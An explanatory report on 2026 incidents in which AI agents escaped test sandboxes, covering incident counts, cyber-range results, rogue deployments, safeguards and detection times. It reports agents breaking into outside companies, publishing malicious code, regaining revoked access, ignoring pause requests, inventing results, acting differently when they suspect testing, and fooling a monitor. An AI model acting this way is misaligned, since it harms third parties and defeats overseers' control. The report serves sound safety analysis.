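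Of the 44 cases, 18 came from METR's own tests of models that companies had shared with it, and two came anonymously from companies. The other 24 were already public, and METR believes that most of them, so at least a dozen, happened during real use.

METR's cases cannot be used to calculate how often such incidents happen, because METR chose which ones to include. In its own tests, METR judged more than 100 solutions to be cheating and kept only the most interesting. Of the public cases, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic may account for more cases only because it publishes more, since a company that reported nothing would not appear in the public cases. METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies failed to notice or did not report.

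Some of the 44 cases were sandbox escapes, but others, such as inventing results, were not. METR included only deliberate acts, not accidents. No agent effectively disabled its monitors or erased the evidence, so routine monitoring could have caught every case.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents "routinely" deceived people or overreached to finish hard tasks or appear to finish them. METR knew of no agent that had taken extreme steps to gain lasting power outside artificial scenarios. Outside security tests, therefore, overreaching on hard tasks seems common, but break-ins at other companies seem rare.

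### What would give a usable rate

AI companies mostly publish their incidents without the number of uneventful runs, and often publish neither, so outsiders usually can't calculate how often incidents happen. Aviation authorities can calculate accidents per million flights because airlines also report the flights that land safely.

Calculating a usable rate would require a fixed definition of an incident that includes failed attempts. Companies would then need to report the total number of runs and hours of agent work, broken down by model and by whether the agent was in training, under test or in public use. Hours matter because a 34-hour run gives an agent many more chances to overstep than a short one. Companies would also need to report how many of those agents had internet access or real credentials, how many had safeguards switched on, and how many had a task they could complete within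 the rules.

Companies would also have to measure what their searches miss. They could plant made-up incidents in their records and see how many the search finds. Or two teams could search separately and compare lists. Suppose one team finds 12 cases and the other finds 10, with 6 on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's cases, so its 10 cases are probably about half of the total, which would be around 20. This estimate would be too low if some cases were so well hidden that both teams were likely to miss them.

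According to The Decoder, METR has asked companies to keep systematic records of incidents and wants outside investigators to be able to search training data to find out how often similar behaviour occurred. The law does not yet require anything like this, and no US law obliged OpenAI to disclose the wiki case. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents within 15 days. The European Commission has confirmed that it received a report about the wiki, but has not confirmed when. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the case does not fit neatly into either of the EU code's categories, security breaches and serious harm.

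OpenAI classed the wiki case as misalignment and not as a security incident, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*. OpenAI says the industry has no clear standard for reporting such behaviour, and in September promised to propose one.

Anthropic could improve its own figure without waiting for a standard. It would need to publish how many of the 141,006 runs actually had internet access, how many transcripts the first search missed, and how many times it ran each exercise that went wrong.

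## How much damage an escaped system could do

The harm from an escape could range from junk edits on a little-used website to a group of agents that nobody can shut down. The table divides this range into four levels and shows where the 2026 incidents fall.

| Level | What it needs | Cases in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuisance and clean-up | Internet access and a reason to use it | OpenAI's agents on public wikis; the UK test |
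| Costly breach of one organisation | A weak point in the target's systems, or a password that someone left exposed | Hugging Face; the company that Claude Opus 4.7 attacked; the security company whose database Claude Mythos 5 entered; probably Meta's case |
| Disruption of critical services | A route into systems that people's lives depend on, and defenders who react too late | None known |
| Agents that persist against efforts to stop them | Computing power, hidden access and good judgement over weeks | None in full, though agents regained administrator rights that OpenAI had taken away |

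Break-ins in which the agent apparently took nothing, such as Gemini's, fall between the first two levels. The victim still has to investigate, replace its passwords and check that the intruder left nothing behind.

An agent doesn't have to reach these levels in order. A hidden group of agents could persist for months without harming anyone. One careless command could stop a hospital's systems in seconds, much as one stopped PocketOS's systems.

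### What kept the damage down

Lack of skill limited only some of the harm. Mythos 5 could not pay for a phone number it had treated as necessary, but it published its malicious package anyway. OpenAI's agents overwrote one another's files and ignored requests to pause, yet they gained administrator access to several Hugging Face server clusters within 13 hours of first running a command there. Poor coordination therefore probably wasn't the main limit on the damage they did.

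Many of the agents attacked Hugging Face because of their false belief about the scorer. Agents that understood the test better would have had less reason to attack, so a more capable system does not always do more harm.

In the UK test, the most important barrier was an alert maintainer who refused the malicious code. PyPI's automated security systems removed Mythos 5's package after about an hour, but 15 systems had already run it. At that rate, about 360 systems would have run it in a full day. The real number would probably have been lower, because security scanners install new packages soon after they appear.

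Luck also helped limit the damage at Hugging Face. The attack's main coordinators stopped partway through, probably because of an outside process that nobody has identified. Another agent held a key it could have used to delete running servers, and decided not to use it. But one agent's restraint is not much protection when hundreds share what they find. If it had posted the key on the message board, and each of the 700 attackers had a one in 1,000 chance of using it destructively, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 50 percent, assuming they decided independently. Copies of the same model tend to decide alike, so the true figure could be quite different.

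Finally, the agents' only goal was to get test answers, but a goal that narrow would not protect anyone if the quickest way to finish a task involved using a system that people depend on.

### The UK institute's tests on simulated networks

AISI's cyber ranges are the best public measure of whether an agent could take over a company's network without human help. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company, which AISI thinks would take human experts about 20 hours. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

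OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish an attack of this kind, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. AISI attributed such gains partly to general improvements in programming and autonomy. If that is right, a developer could build a skilled hacking agent without intending to.

In May AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. According to the results quoted in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026), it succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts on The Last Ones and 3 of 10 on Cooling Tower, a range focused on industrial systems. The rise from three to six successes on The Last Ones could easily be chance, since each version made only ten attempts. The Cooling Tower result was more informative because no model had finished that range before.

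Neither range had active defenders, and the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI then spent five months designing, building and securing a harder range called Zero Energy, with help from the security company SpecterOps. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Zero Energy simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research, and AISI did not deliberately add a way to break in. The models started on a machine connected to the network, had no login for the company's systems, and had to gain administrative control of its research division.

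| Reported | Range | Model | Full successes | Median time and cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | Not given |
| May | The Last Ones | Newer Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 | Not given |
| May | Cooling Tower | Newer Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | Not given |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | None |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours, $429 |
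| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours, $168 |

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the cyber range "to hold for a lot longer". The models tested hypotheses about the systems they were attacking and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

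GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve attempts, but it might not always succeed. A model with a true success rate of 78 percent would have about a 5 percent chance of the same result. The gap between it and GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that attacked Hugging Face in July, is nonetheless too large to be chance. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) calls the results a "rapid advance" since April.

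### How far the December result carries over

Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists as one of the test's main weaknesses that AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not show what an ordinary customer could do. This weakness matters less for escapes, because developers often switch off the same safeguards in the tests from which agents have escaped.

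The lack of a security team matters more. Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines, but no person or AI system to respond to an attack. A typical run took more than 15 hours, long enough for an alert team to shut out the attacker. Hugging Face had working detection in July, but the agents still gained administrator access over a weekend. Hugging Face then shut them out on 13 July. Good defenders may therefore limit a break-in more reliably than they prevent one.

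A setup error in AISI's test also let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the company's outer machines. The result is therefore strong evidence about what the models can do once inside a network, but weak evidence about whether they can get in from outside.

AISI had also turned off one of Windows' protections for stored credentials, and the systems lacked recent security updates. The network was small and had no real users, no old equipment and no cloud login services. Some of these differences would make a real company harder to attack, but neglected old equipment would usually make it easier. AISI thinks a larger budget or better supporting software could improve the models' results.

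The consultancy Booz Allen tested 18 models, and only Claude Mythos broke into a network from outside without credentials and took it over, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking*. The ranking no longer held once Booz Allen added an inexpensive tool to a low-ranked model. A model's score without such tools may therefore understate what it can do with them.

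Models have had less success with real software. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a test in which models look for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39 percent of the challenges labelled hard, up from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any labelled elite, the top category. GPT-6 Astra solved a smaller share of the medium challenges (30 percent) than of the hard ones, so the labels are only a rough guide to difficulty.

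These results help explain why OpenAI rated both Astra models "Critical". A model meets the threshold for that rating if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. AISI considers its results consistent with the rating. The results fit the second condition better, because Zero Energy was one simulated office network and not a collection of real critical systems.

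### From an office network to a critical service

To disrupt a water supply, an agent would usually have to get beyond the office network and into the systems that run pumps and valves. Among AISI's published tests, Cooling Tower comes closest to this. Mythos Preview failed it in April because it got stuck in the ordinary computer network before reaching the industrial equipment, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack such equipment. The three successes in May show that a model can complete the whole attack, at least when nobody is defending the plant.

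The damage may depend as much on how defenders respond as on how good the attacker is. In an exercise, staff from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency broke into two organisations. Starks (2026), in *Water sector passes, government sector fails*, reports that a water facility quickly isolated the intrusion, while a government organisation failed to act on its security alerts. The exercise shows how similar initial break-ins can be contained quickly or become much more serious, though two organisations are too few to generalise from and the attackers were people rather than AI systems.

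An escaped agent could also disrupt a hospital or utility without reaching any special equipment, because staff may be unable to work safely without ordinary records and scheduling systems. This seems the more likely way for one to disrupt a critical service in the next few years. It would require only a poorly secured system and an agent that was mistaken about whose system it was, as Opus 4.7 was. Most such disruptions would still fall far short of the thresholds in the California and New York laws.

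### Agents that resist being shut down

An organisation can usually limit a breach by finding the intruder and cutting off its access. Agents that could survive this would have much longer to do harm. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* covered the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally between 16 February and 16 March 2026, and found that they could plausibly start a small rogue deployment.

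But METR also concluded that the agents could not hide a sizeable deployment from an active investigation by the company, or keep one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

Starting an unmonitored copy of a model may take little more than an employee's normal permissions. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) recounts how METR's David Rein spent three weeks inside Anthropic looking for ways a malicious Claude could escape notice. He found that the usual way of setting up long cloud jobs could leave an agent with enough unmonitored computing power to run about one copy of a leading model.

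An agent could seek extra computing power to finish an ordinary task, without any secret plan. In one case, the developers told Claude Opus 4.6 to use an account for another AI model, but the account had run out of credit. Opus 4.6 noted that the scorer would check only its output, so it found a free model online and used that instead. This evidence shows agents cutting corners to finish their work. 80,000 Hours goes further when it describes rogue deployments as serving the models' "own independent goals".

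Keeping a deployment running is much harder, because a single mistake can expose it. An agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time has only about a 37 percent chance of completing 100 steps without an error. The agents METR studied made obvious errors, such as disguising commands in ways that made them stand out more. Rein wrote 16 good strategies and 16 bad ones for getting past Anthropic's monitoring, and the company's best models could barely tell the good ones from the bad. Rein expected a rogue Claude to last a few days, or weeks at most.

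Money would be another obstacle for agents that had to pay for their own computers. When testers gave Opus 4.7 $5,000, internet access and four days to make as much money as it could, it earned nothing in any of four runs. Agents can steal computing power instead, as OpenAI's did when they took over a Modal customer's application, but theft gives the owner a reason to look for them.

The July attack partly tested METR's forecast that rogue deployments would soon become harder to remove. The agents did things nobody had permitted, but they were not a rogue deployment in METR's sense because OpenAI had launched them itself. They worked on a far larger scale than one hidden copy would. Later agents also used keys that the earlier ones had left behind, so even if staff stop every agent, the next ones can regain some of that access if they find the keys.

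Even so, the agents did not withstand a serious effort to remove them. OpenAI began stopping its runs less than six hours after the alert on 19 July, and Hugging Face had already shut out the attackers. So METR's spring conclusion still fitted the public evidence in July, at least for companies that knew they had an intruder.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) is the closest thing to an update from METR, but it covers abilities relevant to speeding up AI research and does not reassess rogue deployments. Its full title adds that these abilities "are getting harder to measure", which is a problem for any repeat of the spring assessment because that assessment depended on weaknesses METR could observe.

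### The Morris worm

The Morris worm, which Robert Morris released on 2 November 1988, copied itself from one computer to another. Morris did not intend it to damage anything. The program checked whether a machine already had a copy, but Morris worried that administrators would fake a "yes" to keep it out, so he made it ignore one "yes" in seven and install itself anyway. Copies accumulated on machines that the worm reached repeatedly, and many machines slowed until they were useless.

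The US General Accounting Office estimated that the worm cost between $100,000 and $10 million. The higher figure is about $1,700 for each of the roughly 6,000 machines the worm reached. Adjusted for inflation, that $10 million is just under $30 million, less than 3 percent of the $1 billion threshold in the state laws.

As in the 2026 incidents, a program started for a limited purpose caused harm as a side effect. Morris also quickly lost control of the worm. An anonymous message explaining how to stop it got through too late because the worm had clogged the network. The worm spread to far more machines than any escaped agent has. OpenAI's agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers, while the worm infected more than 140 times as many machines.

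An escaped agent is easier to stop than the Morris worm in one respect, because a leading AI model needs powerful and expensive hardware. The worm was small enough to carry everything it needed, so shutting down Morris's own computer would not have stopped it. The models behind the July attack ran on OpenAI's computers throughout, and the company could stop the agents by ending their runs.

In other respects, comparing an escaped system to the worm understates the danger. The worm had a fixed set of methods, so administrators could stop it everywhere once they understood them. But OpenAI's agents found another way to the internet less than two days after the company had closed the previous one. The worm also destroyed no files, whereas agents have copied private data and deleted records. Far more of daily life depends on computers now than in 1988.

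The comparison would be much closer if an agent released a self-copying program. Such a program would not need the model's weights or hardware, and stopping the agent would not stop it. Mythos 5's package ran on other people's machines, but Anthropic did not report that it copied itself from one to another. An agent's mistake would probably cause damage far beyond one organisation only if it spread in a similar way.

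### Evidence that would change the estimate

The most useful next test would repeat Zero Energy with the setup error fixed and a human security team on duty. If GPT-6.2 Astra still won most runs, an escaped agent with a reason to attack a well-run company would look likely to cause a damaging breach. If the team usually caught the model within the first few hours, the July attack would look more like the result of a slow weekend response. AISI expects to test other developers' models too, which would show whether only OpenAI's models have this level of skill.

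The estimate for critical services would rise considerably if a single escape reached a hospital's or utility's working systems, even if it did no harm. Repeating exercises like the American one at dozens of organisations, with AI agents as the attackers, could raise or lower the estimate.

METR could test persistence by giving newer models Rein's 32 strategies again. A score well above chance would suggest that poor judgement no longer holds agents back, and the estimate should rise further if agents kept their access for weeks while a company was trying to remove them. If the models still scored near chance at the end of 2027, despite better hacking skills, a lasting deployment by 2029 would look much less likely.

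Open models could increase the possible damage even if the leading companies make no further progress. In July, AISI found that recent open models matched the hacking ability of closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. If that gap holds, an open model would match GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in mid-November, between about March and June 2027. AISI warns that the gap may not hold for the most recent jumps in ability. But if an open model did solve Zero Energy in 2027, any group with enough hardware could run agents that capable, and no single company could stop them.

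## Whether safeguards and newer models are reducing the risk

Agents have become much better at hacking since July, so safeguards have to improve just to keep the risk from rising. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI have all published signs of improvement, mostly from re-running the summer's incidents with better safeguards or newer models. These re-runs are good evidence about whether the same incidents would happen again, but weaker evidence about new kinds of failure.

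### What the missing safeguards would have done

The agents in the July tests ran without the standing instructions, supporting software and automatic checks that help keep OpenAI's models within bounds when customers use them. OpenAI later found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure while working on ExploitGym can fall more than 100-fold when the model runs with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions.

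This is a large effect for such a simple change, although "can" suggests that 100-fold is the best result, not the typical one. Even a 100-fold reduction might not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because a hundredth of the 700 or so agents that took part is 7, and in July one agent's discovery was enough to draw in hundreds of others. Testers may be reluctant to use a customer's setup in a capability evaluation, since it could hide some of what the model can do.

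OpenAI also checked whether its chain-of-thought monitoring, which was not running on these tests, would have given enough warning. The version in use by late August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The July version might have been slower, because OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to make the later version better at spotting this kind of behaviour.

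For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On 19 July, responders took 5 hours and 34 minutes to begin stopping runs, so the new rule would have cut that time by about 90%. The rule might not have helped in June, when staff traced an alert to a known test and saw no need to stop the test.

Anthropic tried several safeguards on the records of three of its four incidents. The cyber safeguards on Claude Fable 5, the generally available counterpart of Mythos 5, would have blocked all three. They would also have blocked the legitimate part of the exercises, so testers can't simply leave them on. A separate check on risky actions by coding agents would have stopped two of the three. Over the summer, Anthropic built live monitors that reliably catch such behaviour, though it designed them with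 these incidents in mind.

One type of monitor, which reviews records afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's claim that it was in a simulation.

That failure is also a reason to be cautious about OpenAI's result. Some of its July agents wrote openly that they were attacking a real company without permission, which makes such attacks easier for a monitor to detect. A model whose reasoning concludes that its victims are fake would be harder to catch. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that if other models reason like this, developers could lose some of the oversight they need to use leading models safely.

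### How the newer models behave

Anthropic tested eight of its models in simulations of the summer's incidents. One set used a capture-the-flag task that could not be solved within the rules, and Anthropic counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as faking an identity or breaking into an outsider's system. In another set, the model could finish an ordinary programming or data task only by getting past its sandbox. The table covers six of the eight models and includes AISI's count of how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

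| Model, oldest first | Severe harm in impossible security task (Anthropic) | Tried to leave sandbox (Anthropic) | Tried to deliver malicious code (AISI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% | Not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% | Not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% | 8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0.3% |

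Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did far better than Mythos 5 on all three tests. But they did no better than Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 on the first test, which means much of the improvement there reflects how unusually bad Mythos 5 was. A score in that range also does not guarantee safety, since Opus 4.7 deleted a real company's records. The sandbox results look more like steady progress, except for Mythos 5.

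Anthropic's percentages are better for comparing models than for predicting behaviour. Another AI model set up each scenario and tried to draw out bad behaviour, which probably pushed the rates up.

Anthropic also gave the newer models the records of the real incidents, cut off just before the original model did something harmful, and let them take one step. Mythos 5.1 backed off in roughly 75 to 85 percent of re-runs, depending on the incident. Opus 5 always backed off in the Mythos 5 incident but almost never in the one involving Anthropic's internal research model.

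A harder case was the point where the research model had recognised a real company and stopped. Mythos 5.1 stopped there in only about 14 percent of longer re-runs, which was still more often than any other model, including the research model itself.

In a different test, Anthropic deliberately weakened a sandbox and counted how often models used credentials or files from outside it. Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, did so in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 39 percent for Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

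OpenAI's models have moved in the opposite direction. In AISI's simulations, each newer OpenAI model tried to deliver malicious code more often than the last, up to 32 percent of runs for GPT-6 Astra. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes tests that the institute ran before Astra's public release, with its cyber safeguards off. (A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software they rely on.)

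The 32 percent figure may overstate the danger, because Astra usually recognised the simulation. But the evidence that newer models behave better comes from only one developer's models. Järviniemi and colleagues think the rise may be partly due to newer models being better able to overcome the practical obstacles that stopped GPT-5.5.

### Better behaviour or better recognition of tests

A model may behave well in a test because it has recognised that it is being tested. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a model capable of deception could appear harmless under evaluation and behave differently once people are using it. Apollo expects such deception to become harder to detect as models improve.

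A model's suspicions about a test can distort the results in either direction. If it suspects that its targets are simulated, it may attack because it sees no real victim, and so look more dangerous than it is. It may also hold back, and look safer than it is, if it suspects that the testers are studying its conduct.

Claude models have become much more likely to suspect that their conduct is being tested. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in its reasoning in 2 percent of AISI's simulated exercises, and newer Claude models did so far more often. In another test, which AISI describes in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility in 96 percent of cases.

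A change that large could by itself account for a big improvement. Suppose a model attacks in 60 percent of runs when it doesn't suspect that its conduct is being tested, and never attacks when it does. If the share of runs in which it suspects a test rose from 2 to 96 percent, the measured attack rate would fall from about 59 to about 2 percent, even though the model would be just as dangerous to real people as before.

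XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why the newer models behaved better. Anthropic mostly credits changes to training. It removed tasks that rewarded cheating and added tasks that reward a model for stopping. It also notes that the newer models were less likely than Mythos 5 to conclude that they were in a simulation, and less likely to do severe harm even when they reached that conclusion.

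AISI says it cannot confidently attribute the newer models' better behavior to better alignment, because these models are much more aware of being tested. For example, Opus 5.5 never attacked in the institute's replay of its own incident. After reading the model's reasoning, the researchers thought it might have refrained partly because it suspected that its conduct was being tested.

Anthropic's point about simulations does not answer AISI's objection, because a model can become less likely to believe its targets are fake while becoming more likely to suspect that someone is judging its behaviour. Anthropic accepts the general point that models may recognise tests and behave better in them.

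The company's training experiment is better evidence. A copy of Mythos 5 given extra practice on impossible tasks showed less biased reasoning than the released model. The two versions shared much of their training, so a difference in how well they recognise tests is a less obvious explanation for the result. That explanation is still possible, because practice on deliberately broken tasks could teach a model what such tests look like.

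The reasons models gave for holding back also somewhat support Anthropic's position. In AISI's simulations, Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task, whereas Mythos 5 mostly cited practical obstacles. This evidence is not decisive, because a model might give the more principled reason because it suspects that its conduct is being tested. The newer Claude models have probably improved, but nobody can yet tell by how much.

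### How long the incidents went unnoticed

The table shows how long the organisation responsible for the agents took to notice each incident. It omits Meta's case because Meta has not published enough about it.

| Case | Began | Noticed | Time unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: early version of Opus 4.6 | January | August | About seven months |
| Anthropic: the other three incidents | From April | 23–24 July | Up to about three months |
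| Google: Gemini | May | End of July | Two to three months |
| OpenAI: public wikis | 24 May | Apparently by 22 June | About four weeks |
| OpenAI: agents behind the Hugging Face attack | 8 July | 19 July | Eleven days |
| AISI | 25 July | 28 July | Up to three days |

In the two quickest cases, general security monitoring raised an alert while agents were still active. Anthropic found its cases only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to search old records, and Google learned of its own later that month. Even an eleven-day detection time was slow, because Hugging Face had shut the agents out six days before OpenAI's alert.

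These detection times cover only incidents that somebody eventually noticed, so they probably make detection look better than it was. Because detection can take months, an autumn without reported incidents is also weak evidence that safeguards are working. If an incident began in September 2026 and took as long to find as Anthropic's January case, nobody would learn of it until April 2027.

Searches of old records can shorten the wait. By August, AISI had scanned about 40,000 past test transcripts for similar behaviour, iTnews reports.

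### What developers and the institute changed

All three organisations have tightened the isolation of their tests. OpenAI is adding barriers so that a single compromised machine or service cannot open a route to the internet or other internal networks, as the software store did in July. Anthropic moved its riskiest internal security tests to stronger sandboxes. It also wants outside testers, before a test begins, to have the model try to break out under close supervision and without internet access. AISI now works on the principle that a test environment must prevent harm even if the model misbehaves.

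Live monitoring covers much more than it did. OpenAI requires it whenever models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or testing. Anthropic's new monitor can block an action, end the task and alert a person. AISI said in August that it was building live monitoring into future tests.

Anthropic also paused outside security tests of unreleased models, briefly paused its own tests, and held back riskier kinds of training for several weeks. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and has since set clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart.

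Outside investigators have had more access than before. After its work at OpenAI, METR is reviewing Anthropic's incidents, and AISI is sharing the transcripts of its own incident with METR.

Reforms like these can leave gaps, as Anthropic found earlier in the year. In April it began a company-wide effort to strengthen its security, moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, while its product teams paused most new features. The company now says that the effort overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. Around the time of that effort, Claude was breaking into real companies' systems during such evaluations.

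OpenAI had another lapse after its July reforms. In September, less than a month after the company published its new controls, one of its research models gained limited internet access. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, a much more cautious response than in early July, when it resumed security tests a day after replacing the compromised software store.

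In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says that its frontier training now runs without live internet access and that its strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can also stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. That doesn't include the time people take to decide to give the order, which was hours on 19 July.

### Developers and users outside these reforms

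Most of the new protections apply only within the organisations that built them. Anthropic's rules for outside testers apply to those who test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards, and a developer with no such rules can hire the same contractors. Some companies that have published little may have good protections, but outsiders cannot check.

Openly released models are harder to safeguard. A downloaded model comes with the good habits it learned in training, although whoever runs it can train them away, but it doesn't come with isolation, monitoring or the authority to stop a run. OpenAI's 100-fold reduction came from the software and instructions around the model, so people running an equally capable open model would have to build something similar. A careful company might do so, but someone who wants the model to attack has no reason to.

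Strict safeguards also hinder defenders, as Hugging Face found when commercial models' filters blocked its requests. Sherman (2026) points out in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* that a Chinese open model helped an American company respond to an attack by American models. Restricting open models might therefore remove a useful defence as well as a danger. Trusted access to less restricted commercial models could make safeguards less of an obstacle for defenders, provided they can get it before an attack begins.

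### What would show that safeguards are keeping pace

Developers could stage harmless escapes during real tests without warning the staff on duty, then measure how long people take to notice and stop them. If those times fell to minutes and stayed there as the agents became more capable, that would be better evidence than a search of old records. An outside group such as METR should design some of the escapes, so that the tests include behaviour the monitors' builders did not anticipate.

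Developers could also publish, with each conduct-test score, how often the model suspected it was being tested. The most useful comparison would give Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2 tasks that neither model usually suspects are tests, perhaps ones adapted from ordinary work. Anthropic's claim that better training explains the improvement would look right if Mythos 5.2 still overstepped far less often, but AISI's doubt would be justified if the gap mostly disappeared. Running the same test on successive OpenAI models would show whether Astra's high attack rate carries over to settings it believes are real.

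Some agents will probably escape again, so how people discover the next incident will matter as much as the number of incidents. If a live monitor stopped an agent before it reached anyone outside, that would be evidence that the safeguards were working. If a developer had all these controls in place and a victim still noticed the next serious break-in before the developer did, that would be strong evidence that the safeguards were falling behind.
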